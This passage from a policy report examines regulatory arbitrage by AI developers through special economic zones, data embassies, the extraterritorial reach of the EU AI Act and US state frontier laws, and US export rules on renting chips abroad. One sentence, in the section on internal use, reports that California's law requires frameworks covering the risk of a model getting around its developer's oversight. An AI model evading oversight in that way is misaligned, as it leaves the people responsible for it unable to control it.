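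Inconsistent rules can encourage arbitrage. A foreign bank entering Kazakhstan under domestic law has to set up a subsidiary, but in the Astana International Financial Centre (AIFC) it can open a branch, which is cheaper. Currency rules limit what the branch can do, but it still competes with domestic banks to lend to Kazakh companies.

To reduce these risks, the IMF recommended that one regulator be clearly responsible for each activity wherever feasible. If only AFSA or only the domestic regulator could license an Islamic bank, the bank could not choose between them, and neither regulator could attract it with weaker standards. Where two regimes must remain, the authorities should agree on consistent and ideally identical rules, and show each other drafts before finalising them.

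The evidence for these risks is mostly about incentives. The IMF did not assess the AIFC's own rules or name a firm that had exploited a gap between the regimes. It argued that small inconsistencies could become important later because the government planned to expand the list of services the centre could offer to residents. The principle also has a drawback, since a single regulator's mistakes affect the whole market and there is no second regime for comparison.

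For AI, a government would first have to decide what counts as one activity. An Islamic bank is easy to identify, but a model that a company trains in a zone, tests internally and then sells to hospitals could involve a zone authority, a national AI regulator and a health ministry. Making each responsible for one stage would follow the IMF's principle but would not settle who judges the developer as a whole.

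### The Dubai and Abu Dhabi financial zones

A 2004 federal law bars companies in the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) and Abu Dhabi Global Market from taking deposits from the United Arab Emirates' domestic market and from dealing in its currency, the dirham. Like the limits in Astana, these protect monetary policy and have no obvious bearing on software.

Latham & Watkins' *AI in the UAE* (2025) reports that DIFC amended its data protection regulations to cover AI systems that process personal data. Companies must take measures to protect that data, disclose how they use it and offer settings that favour privacy. DIFC also offers a special licence for AI companies, with lower costs and more flexibility in setting up, but the paper does not describe it as a release from any safety duty. Both financial zones oversee financial firms' use of AI through their own legal frameworks,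 and their regulators and federal authorities have jointly adopted non-binding guidelines on that use.

The zone's data rules add specific duties for AI, while the UAE's main federal statement on AI development, a June 2024 charter of 12 principles, is not binding. A developer looking for special treatment would do better with the federal government, because a 2018 law lets the Cabinet grant interim licences and temporary exemptions from federal law to innovative projects in areas that lack regulation.

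### Data embassies

A zone replaces the host country's law with special rules that the host has approved, while a data embassy uses the law of another country. A government that fears a natural disaster or a cyberattack at home can therefore store its records abroad without giving the host legal control of them. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* dates the first data embassy to a 2017 agreement that allowed Estonia to keep data in Luxembourg under Estonian control. Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026) reports that Monaco also has one in Luxembourg, but that few countries have adopted the idea.

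In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would apply this idea to companies as well as governments. Despite its name, the draft contains no general rules on AI. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) describes three types of hub, each either a whole data centre or a separate part of one. A foreign government, or "guest country", would run a private hub for its own use. In an extended hub, an authorised operator would serve itself or others under the guest country's law. A Saudi provider would run a virtual hub, where a foreign state's law would govern customers' content.

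Private and extended hubs could cover much more than stored data. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* lists their purpose as hosting data, applications, infrastructure and services. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) says the guest country's laws would govern data and services on the terms of an agreement between the two governments. Together, these descriptions are broad enough to include a training run, which is a computing job on the hub's infrastructure. In the narrower virtual hub, a customer's model weights might count as content, but the training itself would probably stay under Saudi law.

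An American developer that trained a model in an extended hub under American law would not face lighter safety rules than at home. The agreement with Saudi Arabia would have to settle whether "American law" included state laws on frontier AI. A developer would have more opportunity for arbitrage if it could use a guest country other than its own, because it could then pick the lightest law on offer while using the same building and chips. But each guest country would need an agreement with Saudi Arabia, and either government could add a condition to prevent this.

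Inspectors could find it harder to obtain information than under ordinary law. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the draft would give private hubs immunities for their staff, premises, communications, data and technology. Saudi inspectors might therefore be unable to enter the hubs, and the guest country's inspectors would be thousands of kilometres away.

The draft was still not law in January 2026, as Semafor reported, and there was no sign of its enactment by early December.

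Kazakhstan's plan has widened within a year. In March 2026, Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov described a data embassy as a way for foreign states to keep data in Kazakhstan under their full legal control, according to Lada.kz's *Казахстан готов стать хранилищем данных мировых держав*. On 2 October, Deputy Prime Minister and AI minister Zhaslan Madiyev said the government was working on a regime for large cloud and technology companies. Trend (2026) reported that they would operate under "a separate international legal framework".

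Madiyev did not explain whose law would apply. The plan would resemble a Saudi extended hub if each company kept its home country's law, or the AIFC if Kazakhstan wrote new rules for data centres. However, the constitutional clause that the IMF quoted in 2023 allowed a special regime only for finance and only in Astana. Madiyev did not mention training either, but he presented the regime alongside a project with the chip designer Nvidia. A company that operates its data centre under separate law would presumably want that law to cover whatever it runs there, including any training.

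G42, an AI group based in Abu Dhabi, offers data embassies commercially to governments that want to use AI before they have built enough data centres at home. Computer Weekly's *G42 introduces Digital Embassies framework for sovereign AI* explains that agreements between governments would keep a country's data, systems and AI workloads under its own law, while software called Greenshield controls access and keeps audit records wherever the work runs. "Workloads" would naturally include training, so a government could train a national model in the UAE, where G42 is also involved in a very large AI campus, and keep the model under its own law. A private frontier developer could not buy the same treatment unless its government included the developer in an agreement.

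### Exemptions from AI safety law

None of these zones in Oman, Kazakhstan, the UAE and Saudi Arabia is known to exempt frontier developers from an AI safety law. The UAE and Saudi Arabia, the two Gulf states with the largest AI plans, seem to have had no such law. Latham & Watkins found that the UAE relied mainly on non-binding AI principles, together with general laws on matters such as personal data and cybercrime. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) lists Saudi policies, risk frameworks and drafts, and CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* describes the kingdom's guideline on generative AI as non-binding. A developer could find light AI rules in either country without entering a zone.

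Oman's decrees contain no explicit exemption from AI safety rules either. Whether Kazakhstan's data embassy regime creates one depends on its text, because a separate legal framework could displace domestic AI rules without naming them.

A zone can exempt developers only from its host's law. Duties that California or the EU imposes because of where a developer is based or whom it serves still apply. For now, zones therefore mainly offer developers cheaper and faster construction, lower taxes and familiar contract law.

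That could change if a host country adopts strict AI rules after it has set up a separate jurisdiction. Oman's financial centre would be outside a new AI act by default, even if nobody had intended to exempt AI companies. Lawmakers can avoid this by naming the zones in the act. Dubai did so in its 2023 law on self-driving vehicles, which applies throughout the emirate, including the free zones. Under that law, no such vehicle may use the roads without a licence from the transport authority.

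## How far a country's AI rules reach

A rule's trigger is the fact that makes it apply, such as training in a country or selling to its residents. Moving abroad frees a developer from a rule only if the developer then no longer does what triggers it. A developer can avoid a rule triggered by training if it trains its next model elsewhere, but a rule triggered by sales still applies as long as it sells to the country's residents.

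A developer that relocates has to check whether each of a country's rules still applies to it, because the same move can free it from that country's copyright law but leave its safety duties there unchanged.

### Where the training happened

A copyright claim over AI training can depend on where the training took place. Getty Images, an American photo agency, accused the London company Stability AI of copying 12 million of its pictures to train Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. Stability argued that the case did not belong in Britain because the training had run elsewhere on Amazon's computers, according to Castanet's *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images*.

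British copyright covers only copying in Britain. Some of Stability's staff and contractors worked there, so Getty argued that some of the copying might have happened there. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* describes how hard this was to prove, because the training process was complicated and Stability had kept few records of it. Stability's witnesses testified at trial that all the work had run on cloud servers outside Britain and that nobody would have needed to download the training data to a British computer. Getty dropped the claim at the end of the trial, in June 2025.

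Getty's remaining copyright claim relied on a different rule, Britain's ban on importing an "infringing copy", which includes an article made abroad in a way that would have infringed copyright in Britain. Getty argued that the model's weights were such an article. In the High Court's judgment of 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" can be intangible (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But she held that the weights were not an infringing copy, because they do not store the pictures. She remarked that Getty might be able to bring such a case "where the Model was in fact trained" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Getty is also suing Stability in the United States.

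University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that British copyright law will not reach companies that train their models outside Britain. That goes further than the judgment in Getty's case against Stability. According to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*, the judge had the court's order record that she had not ruled on the training claim. Evidence of copying on a British computer might have changed the result. Still, Stability avoided the claim without moving its engineers out of London.

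The judge allowed Getty to appeal on the import claim, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in 2026 that the Court of Appeal was about to hear it. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that if Getty wins, a model trained abroad on unlicensed work could be an infringing copy in Britain. But Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that the weights enter Britain only when someone there downloads them. People who use Stable Diffusion through a website send requests to servers abroad, so Stability could withdraw the download and still serve British customers through the website.

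In 2024 Semafor reported that an investor had suggested a Gulf zone with no copyright law, where developers could train models without fear of lawsuits. No government in the region appeared to be considering the idea. Such a zone would help developers avoid laws like Britain's, but the EU has tried to make its rules apply wherever a model is trained.

### Sales and output in the EU

Whether the EU's AI Act applies depends mainly on where a model is offered. Under Article 2(1)(a), the law covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether or not the provider is established in the EU. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time, whether paid or free.

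Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires providers based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before offering a general-purpose AI model there. Some open-source models are exempt. Mondaq's *A Practical Guide to the Extraterritorial Reach of the AI Act* calls these representatives "crucial". They give the AI Office a contact within the EU.

Article 2(1)(c) of the EU AI Act applies to foreign providers and users of an AI system if someone in the EU uses the system's output, even if they sell nothing there. Suppose a recruitment firm in Brazil ranks job applicants with an AI tool and sends the ranking to an employer in Paris. The Act covers the firm, even though the tool never leaves Brazil. Recital 22 refers to output intended for use in the EU, so a ranking that reached Paris by accident would probably not count.

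The output trigger covers AI systems, which are finished products such as the recruitment tool, but not the general-purpose models inside them. If a developer has kept its model off the European market, the Paris employer's use of the tool's output does not subject that developer to the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

Those duties increase with training compute. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission and can argue that its model is an exception. The threshold applies to total compute, so a developer cannot get under it by splitting the training between countries.

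The Act also ties copyright duties to where a model is offered. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including owners' opt-outs from data mining. Recital 106 explains that this duty applies wherever the copying for training took place, so that no provider gains an advantage in the EU from weaker copyright standards elsewhere. Under this approach, the location of Stability's servers would not matter once it offered Stable Diffusion in the EU.

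However, Recital 106 does not create a duty by itself, because a recital only helps courts interpret a law. A court could read Article 53 narrowly, since EU copyright law normally covers only copying inside the EU. The AI Office enforces the duty in Article 53, and its fines do not compensate a photo agency.

### Before a model goes on sale

Because the AI Act's reach depends on sales, internal use falls largely outside it. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market, although tests in real-world conditions remain covered. Article 2(6) excludes models that serve only scientific research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as reproduced by SpringLex (2024), also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

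If a developer sells a model, Article 53 of the Act requires it to document how it trained and tested the model, including some of the work done before the sale. A developer that never sells the model may never have to do this. Recital 97 says that the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A laboratory could therefore train a powerful model in Paris and use it for a year to design the next one, with few obligations to the AI Office.

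California, New York and Illinois all regulate AI developers' internal use of their models. Section 22757.12 of California's law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that covers how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also review its safeguards before it uses a model extensively inside the company. Section 1421 of the amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's text, contains nearly the same list of duties.

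The table compares these two texts with Illinois' SB 315 as described in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* and by Davis Wright Tremaine. The dates for California and New York come from Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
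|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Link to the state | None in the text | Developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Local users are enough, in Crowell & Moring's view |
| Internal use | Framework and regular summaries of risk | Framework and regular summaries of risk | Confidential risk assessments, normally every three months |
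| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

The amended text of New York's RAISE Act does not use cost to decide which models it covers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version follows California's definition. Levi and colleagues write that New York covers only models that cost more than $100 million in computing, but that test was in the original act.

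Section 22757.11 of California's law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. Read literally, this includes a laboratory in Shenzhen with no connection to California. A court would be unlikely to apply the law to such a laboratory, because California courts presume that state laws do not cover conduct entirely outside the state, and the US Constitution limits a court's power over defendants with no ties to the state.

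Section 1425 of New York's law limits the law's reach, but the word "operating" in that section is broad enough to cover some internal use. If engineers in Manhattan work with a model whose weights are stored in Norway, the model is arguably operating partly in New York. Section 1428 also prohibits a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The developer must renew the statement when ownership of the model changes, so a transfer to a foreign subsidiary would be recorded.

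### Company size

California and New York add up the previous calendar year's revenue of all companies under common control to decide whether a developer passes the $500 million threshold for the heavier duties. A developer whose group is above the threshold therefore can't avoid those duties by putting its model in a small foreign subsidiary.

Revenue is a poor measure of a laboratory that raises billions from investors and sells nothing. Once it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, the laboratory would have to report serious safety incidents, and in California it could not punish employees who warned the authorities of a catastrophic danger. But it would not need a safety framework or have to send summaries of internal risks. The fines in the two acts also apply only to large developers. A company that sells nothing could therefore have fewer duties than one selling an equally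 capable model.

### Three developers in one zone

Three hypothetical companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each train the same model in the same zone outside the EU and the United States. Neither the zone nor its host country has an AI safety law. Training takes 2 × 10^26 operations, which is above both the European and the American thresholds. Each company belongs to a group with more than $500 million in revenue. None has staff or servers in the EU or the United States, and their only users in either place are Europeans who buy from Alder through its website. Birch sells only in Brazil and India. Cedar sells to nobody and uses its model to write software and run experiments.

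The AI Act applies to Alder because of its European customers. Alder must appoint a representative in the EU, document its training, adopt a copyright policy and meet the duties for models with systemic risk. The zone does not help it with any of these obligations.

Birch has no duties in Europe as a model provider. One of its Brazilian customers might come under the Act by sending results to Paris, as the recruitment firm did. New York's law could apply if a customer ran Birch's model at a New York office, because section 1425 does not specify who must operate the model. Birch can reduce that risk by restricting where its customers use the model.

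Cedar has no duties under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The American states regulate internal use, but Cedar has no activities in any of them. Only the ordinary law of the zone and its host country, such as criminal law, clearly applies.

The result changes if all three companies open a research office in San Francisco and their engineers there work on the models remotely.

| | EU AI Act | State laws, without a US office | California, with an office in San Francisco |
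|---|---|---|---|
| Alder: sells to Europeans | Duties for models with systemic risk | Probably none | All duties of a large developer |
| Birch: sells elsewhere | None as a model provider | Probably none, unless a customer operates the model there | All duties of a large developer |
| Cedar: internal use only | None as a model provider | Probably none | Framework, summaries of internal risk and incident reports |

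The last column assumes a court would consider the engineers a sufficient tie to California. Birch would then have to publish a transparency report when it released its model in Brazil, because SB 53 does not limit its definition of "deploy" by location. Cedar would be exempt from the framework and summary requirements if its group's revenue fell below $500 million.

Whether the state laws apply to Cedar depends heavily on where it can find researchers. It can avoid those laws if it recruits enough researchers outside the United States, but if the people it needs will work only in San Francisco, California's law covers its model even though the model runs on computers thousands of miles away. The location of scarce staff is therefore a better trigger for regulating internal use than the location of chips or customers, though remote work and visas for foreign researchers would weaken it over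 time.

### When one government accepts another's rules

Laws that apply to developers across borders can also overlap. A company with users in Europe and all three states may have to report the same incident to several authorities by different deadlines. Recognition reduces this burden by letting the company comply with one government's rules in place of another's.

Section 22757.13 of California's SB 53 lets a developer comply with the state's incident-reporting rules by meeting designated federal ones instead. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and if it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The option applies once a developer tells the office that it intends to use the designated document.

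If the developer then breaks the federal standard, it also breaks California law. Even voluntary federal guidance can qualify, and would become binding on any developer that chose this route. The office must cancel the designation if the federal standard no longer meets the conditions.

California could accept a federal incident-reporting rule that doesn't require reports to the state, and so could receive fewer reports. New York avoids this by requiring developers to send copies of their federal reports to its office at the same time. In both states, a federal rule can replace only the incident-reporting requirements, not the safety framework or the summaries of internal risk. Neither provision extends to foreign law.

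Financial regulators sometimes accept compliance with another country's rules in place of their own, an arrangement often called substituted compliance. After the 2008 crisis, Congress extended American rules on swaps to business abroad with a direct and significant connection to US commerce. A Japanese bank that dealt with American clients could have faced two sets of rules for its risk controls. In December 2013 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates most American swaps, compared its requirements with those of Australia, Canada, the EU, Hong Kong, Japan and Switzerland, and let dealers from these places satisfy some of its requirements by following their home rules.

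The commission compared the rules one requirement at a time. Dealers remained registered with the commission, which could still take action against a dealer that broke the home-country rules the commission had accepted. A California regulator could in principle treat an EU safety document the same way, but it would need a new legal power and some confidence that the EU enforced its own rules.

Recognizing another country's safety rules removes duplicate work, and it does not reward developers for moving to a lighter regime as long as the regulator refuses to recognize weak regimes. Cedar's zone would not qualify because it has no safety rules to compare.

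### Can a government enforce its rules abroad?

Critics of extraterritorial rules object that a government can claim authority over a foreign company without being able to enforce it. Inspectors can't enter a data centre abroad without permission, and courts traditionally refuse to collect a foreign government's fines. In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €30.5 million over its database of faces from the internet. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the Netherlands or the EU and called the decision unenforceable.

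Unlike Clearview, Alder has European sales to lose. The Commission can restrict Alder's model or withdraw it from the EU market, so it can punish the company without help from the host country. A rule triggered by sales is therefore easiest to enforce against the companies that matter most to local users. It works less well against a developer that publishes its weights for free and has no other business in Europe. Putting the weights on the European market brings the developer under the Act, but an order to withdraw them can't erase the copies people already have.

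Market sanctions would not work against Cedar. A foreign regulator would need information from Cedar's staff, its chip suppliers or the host government. Export controls on the chips might give the regulator more influence over Cedar than an AI safety law would.

### Rules for people who had no vote

Extraterritorial rules can also intrude on other countries' choices. If Birch later wanted European customers, it might retrain its model to comply with EU rules and sell the same version in Brazil, because maintaining two versions would cost more. Brazilians would then use a model shaped by rules they had no part in making.

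The usual reply is that a government may set conditions for its own market. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although almost all the farms were in other states. The justices rejected the argument that a state law is invalid simply because it changes how businesses operate elsewhere. The case concerned American constitutional law, but its reasoning fits the AI Act well, because the Act applies when a company sells in Europe. Birch can avoid the Act by not selling there, and Brazil can still write stricter rules.

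This reply doesn't justify a rule that would bind Cedar, which has no customers anywhere. A government would have to rely on the harm Cedar's model might cause across borders. Competition authorities have long used harm at home to justify action against foreign cartels, but they can usually point to prices the cartel raised. With an unreleased model, the harm may be only possible, and a government that waits for evidence may be too late to prevent it. A claim over Cedar is easier to defend if it is limited to the most dangerous capabilities and to information, and does not give one country a veto over another's research.

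Governments that claim authority over AI development beyond their borders must expect others to do the same. American officials who want to regulate a model trained in the Gulf will find it harder to object when Beijing blocks the sale of a company that has already moved to Singapore, as it did with Manus.

The same dispute exists within the United States. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the December 2025 executive order's call for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones". Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three state frontier laws as substantially harmonised so far, and as a de facto national standard. That weakens the complaint about conflicting demands but strengthens the one that three legislatures are making rules for the whole country.

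Lancieri and his co-authors think governments may respond by harmonising their rules in clubs of countries with similar interests. Members could recognise each other's rules and apply their own to outsiders that sell to them. However, Lancieri and his co-authors expect differing interests and high stakes to obstruct such agreements and push countries towards isolation. A club would also have no direct authority over a developer like Cedar unless the host country joined.

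## Compute hubs and export controls that follow the chips

American export controls apply to a chip wherever it goes, so they can reach a developer that has no customers, staff or servers in the United States. Most developers of advanced AI use chips from American designers such as Nvidia, and a company that trains a large model in a zone without AI laws still needs thousands of them.

The controls also gave Chinese developers a reason to rent chips outside China. This helped create some of today's compute hubs, places that host large AI data centres mainly for foreign companies.

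### How Chinese developers came to rent in Southeast Asia

The October 2022 controls on AI chips covered sales to China itself, so a Chinese company could still have bought the chips through a subsidiary elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that route by also requiring a licence to send the chips to a third country "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

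The rule did not expressly mention renting. A Malaysian company could buy chips for its own data centre and sell computing time to a developer in Beijing. The developer would upload its data and code, train a model and download the weights, and the chips would never enter China or belong to a Chinese company.

Demand for the chips then fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, according to National Law Review (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers. But import figures are a poor measure of renting, because American cloud companies and local businesses also use data centres in these countries, and some importers may have sent chips on to China illegally. There seems to be no reliable public total for rented chips.

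In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 2,400 chips. The newspaper later reported that an Indonesian telecoms company had bought 32 racks of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, about 2,300 chips in all, for a Shanghai AI company to use.

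Mint's *Nvidia chip row* also mentions allegations that intermediaries smuggled $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China. Anyone who did this broke the law by moving the hardware, whereas the renters left it where it was. If the renting was lawful, it was a clear case of regulatory arbitrage, since a Chinese developer got to use the same chips and could train the same model.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

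The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.)

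A company now needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) to certain customers. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A Shenzhen company therefore cannot avoid the rule by renting through a Singapore subsidiary.

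The rule also applies after the sale. Suppose a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor buys 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips for local customers and later rents 800 of them to the Shenzhen company. The chips have not moved, but BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Malaysia, and the operator needs a licence for it. This requirement applies to whoever has the chips, even if they had no part in the original export. Export rules often exempt foreign-made products that contain only a little American technology, but an operator cannot rely on that exemption if it knows about the restricted use.

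An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between two buildings, even if their only connection is digital. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026) quotes the definition of linked data centres, which covers sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data "as a unified whole". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that the rule is unclear on whether an operator must add up the computing it sells to separate restricted customers. If it doesn't have to, ten unrelated Chinese companies could each rent just under the limit from the same site.

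The rule also covers indirect customers. An Australian company that rents chips in Johor could trigger it by training a model for a Chinese company, helping to train one, or just supplying one. The data centre's operator would need to know what the Australian company does for its customers, but many existing contracts don't give the operator the right to ask.

Chip sellers must obtain information about how a data centre screens its customers, including how it checks for direct or indirect ownership or control from the restricted countries. If the centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. Without this presumption, a seller would be safer asking no questions.

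National Law Review reports that BIS wanted the ownership checks to stop companies avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". The checks are broader than the licence test, which depends on headquarters and ultimate parents. This difference could matter for companies like Manus, an AI company that moved from China to Singapore. A similar company might have very influential Chinese shareholders but no Chinese parent, and it is unclear whether a seller that discovered this would need a licence.

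Data centres that already provided a "significant volume" of computing to restricted customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, not just apply for one. Those that continue without one may face future export restrictions. The rule does not define "significant volume", but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests that it probably includes anything above 12 million TPP.

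Commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses the next video on a social media app, are exempt. The exemption does not cover systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software. A Chinese social media company could therefore rent a large cluster to rank videos, but the provider would need a licence if the company switched the chips to training a chatbot.

### Licences for five countries

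A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will rent them. BIS says these countries present a higher-than-normal risk of chip diversion. BIS will decide applications case by case, considering how well the country enforces its own export controls and whether it cooperates with the agency.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement if the exporter files monthly reports. These must include the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, the quantity and the date, according to a second National Law Review article (2026). An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for one. Both need a licence to serve restricted customers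 above the threshold.

These two sets of rules do not cover data centres in the United States. National Law Review explains that BIS is regulating exports, and chips installed in Virginia have not been exported. The new rule, by its terms, would let a Chinese company rent them.

### The threshold in chips and training runs

TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate. It is the chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 989.5 × 16 gives a TPP of 15,832. The threshold in chips is then:

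12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

It takes fewer of the newer chips to exceed the threshold. National Law Review estimates that 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 223 of its B300 chips are enough. The Indonesian deal would be about seven times the threshold, and the Malaysian one about three times if the servers contained H100s.

AI laws in Europe and the American states count the total operations used to train a model, so a comparison needs a length of time. Chips also spend part of a training run waiting for data or for each other. Assume that they achieve 40 per cent of their peak speed and run for a year:

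1. Peak speed at 16 bits: 12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17.
2. Speed in use: 7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 = 3 × 10^17.
3. Operations in a year of 31.5 million seconds: about 9.5 × 10^24.

That is just under the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and less than a tenth of California's 10^26. Many developers now do part of their training with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but let the same chip do about twice as many operations.

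| | 16-bit training | 8-bit training |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in a year | 9.5 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| Time to reach the EU's 10^25 | About 386 days | About 193 days |
| Time to reach California's 10^26 | About 10.6 years | About 5.3 years |

A developer would need about 8,000 H100s, more than ten times the threshold, to reach 10^26 operations at 16 bits within a year, and about 32,500 to do so in 90 days. The rule should therefore catch any Chinese developer that rents enough chips in one place for a frontier training run, as long as the data centre's operator knows who the customer is.

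Smaller runs can still produce good models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. A company renting 757 H100s, one fewer than would exceed the threshold, could use that many chip-hours in about five months. V3 was among the strongest openly available models when it was released in December 2024, though it is far behind today's best models.

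The threshold is lower than the one in President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which set limits on chip exports worldwide. That rule would have let a customer obtain 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, and the new rule formally repeals it.

### Was the renting already illegal?

BIS claims that some offshore renting has needed a licence since 2023. On its reading, a chip is "for" a Chinese company if that company is the chip's only or main user, even when a Malaysian company owns it. Some data centres and their suppliers may therefore have broken the law for three years without realising it.

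The 2023 wording is broad enough to make this a serious argument. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also reminded exporters of the requirement before the new rule appeared. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that companies had asked whether the requirement survived the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS (2026) replied in May guidance that it did, because it predated that rule.

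But the same guidance told genuine data centre operators that they did not have to stop if they otherwise complied with export rules. The November rule describes its controls as both "new restrictions" and "a logical extension of existing controls", and neither phrase suggests that all large-scale renting was already covered. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The vote suggests that lawmakers saw a gap, but it does not prove that renting was lawful, because Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt.

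Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about earlier data centres "significant but contestable". BIS's case is strongest against a data centre built for a single Chinese tenant, and much weaker against one with a few Chinese customers among many.

Even the scope of the old rule is unclear. National Law Review describes a 50 per cent test that applies when a restricted company is the main user of a data centre. Steptoe refers instead to the main user of the item, and warns that this could affect servers an operator sets aside for one Chinese customer. If Steptoe is right, a single rented server could need a licence even if it is far below 12 million TPP.

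The dispute also adds a risk for any company considering arbitrage. BIS has announced a new rule and claimed that some of the earlier activity was already illegal, so a company could face penalties for business it finished before the announcement. Partnoy's test of reasonable belief would be a sensible way to decide which of those companies deserve punishment.

### How host governments have responded

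BIS can refuse a licence on its own, but it needs help from Southeast Asian governments to inspect data centres in their countries. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control system.

Malaysia had begun to tighten its own controls before the rule. In July 2025 it began requiring permits to export American AI chips or send them through the country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the trade minister has since said data centres will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

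Those disclosures would help Malaysia find missing chips. If a data centre imports 10,000 chips but uses only enough electricity to run 2,000, officials have a reason to visit. The disclosures would tell them much less about who rents the chips. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so a customer at the BIS threshold uses roughly 1 megawatt before cooling. In a 100-megawatt data centre, officials could not tell from total electricity use whether such a customer came from Shenzhen or Kuala Lumpur.

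In early 2025 prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about where servers would end up. The servers may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. A government can act in a case like this without adopting American export rules, because lying to a supplier is an offence under its own law. Prosecuting a data centre that openly rents chips to a Chinese customer would be harder without a new law against it.

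Host countries have mixed incentives. Data centres bring investment, and Chinese tenants pay rent like any others. But a country that appears lax on enforcement may find it harder to obtain chips, including for its own companies. BIS has added to this pressure by considering a country's enforcement record in each licence decision.

### The Abu Dhabi campus

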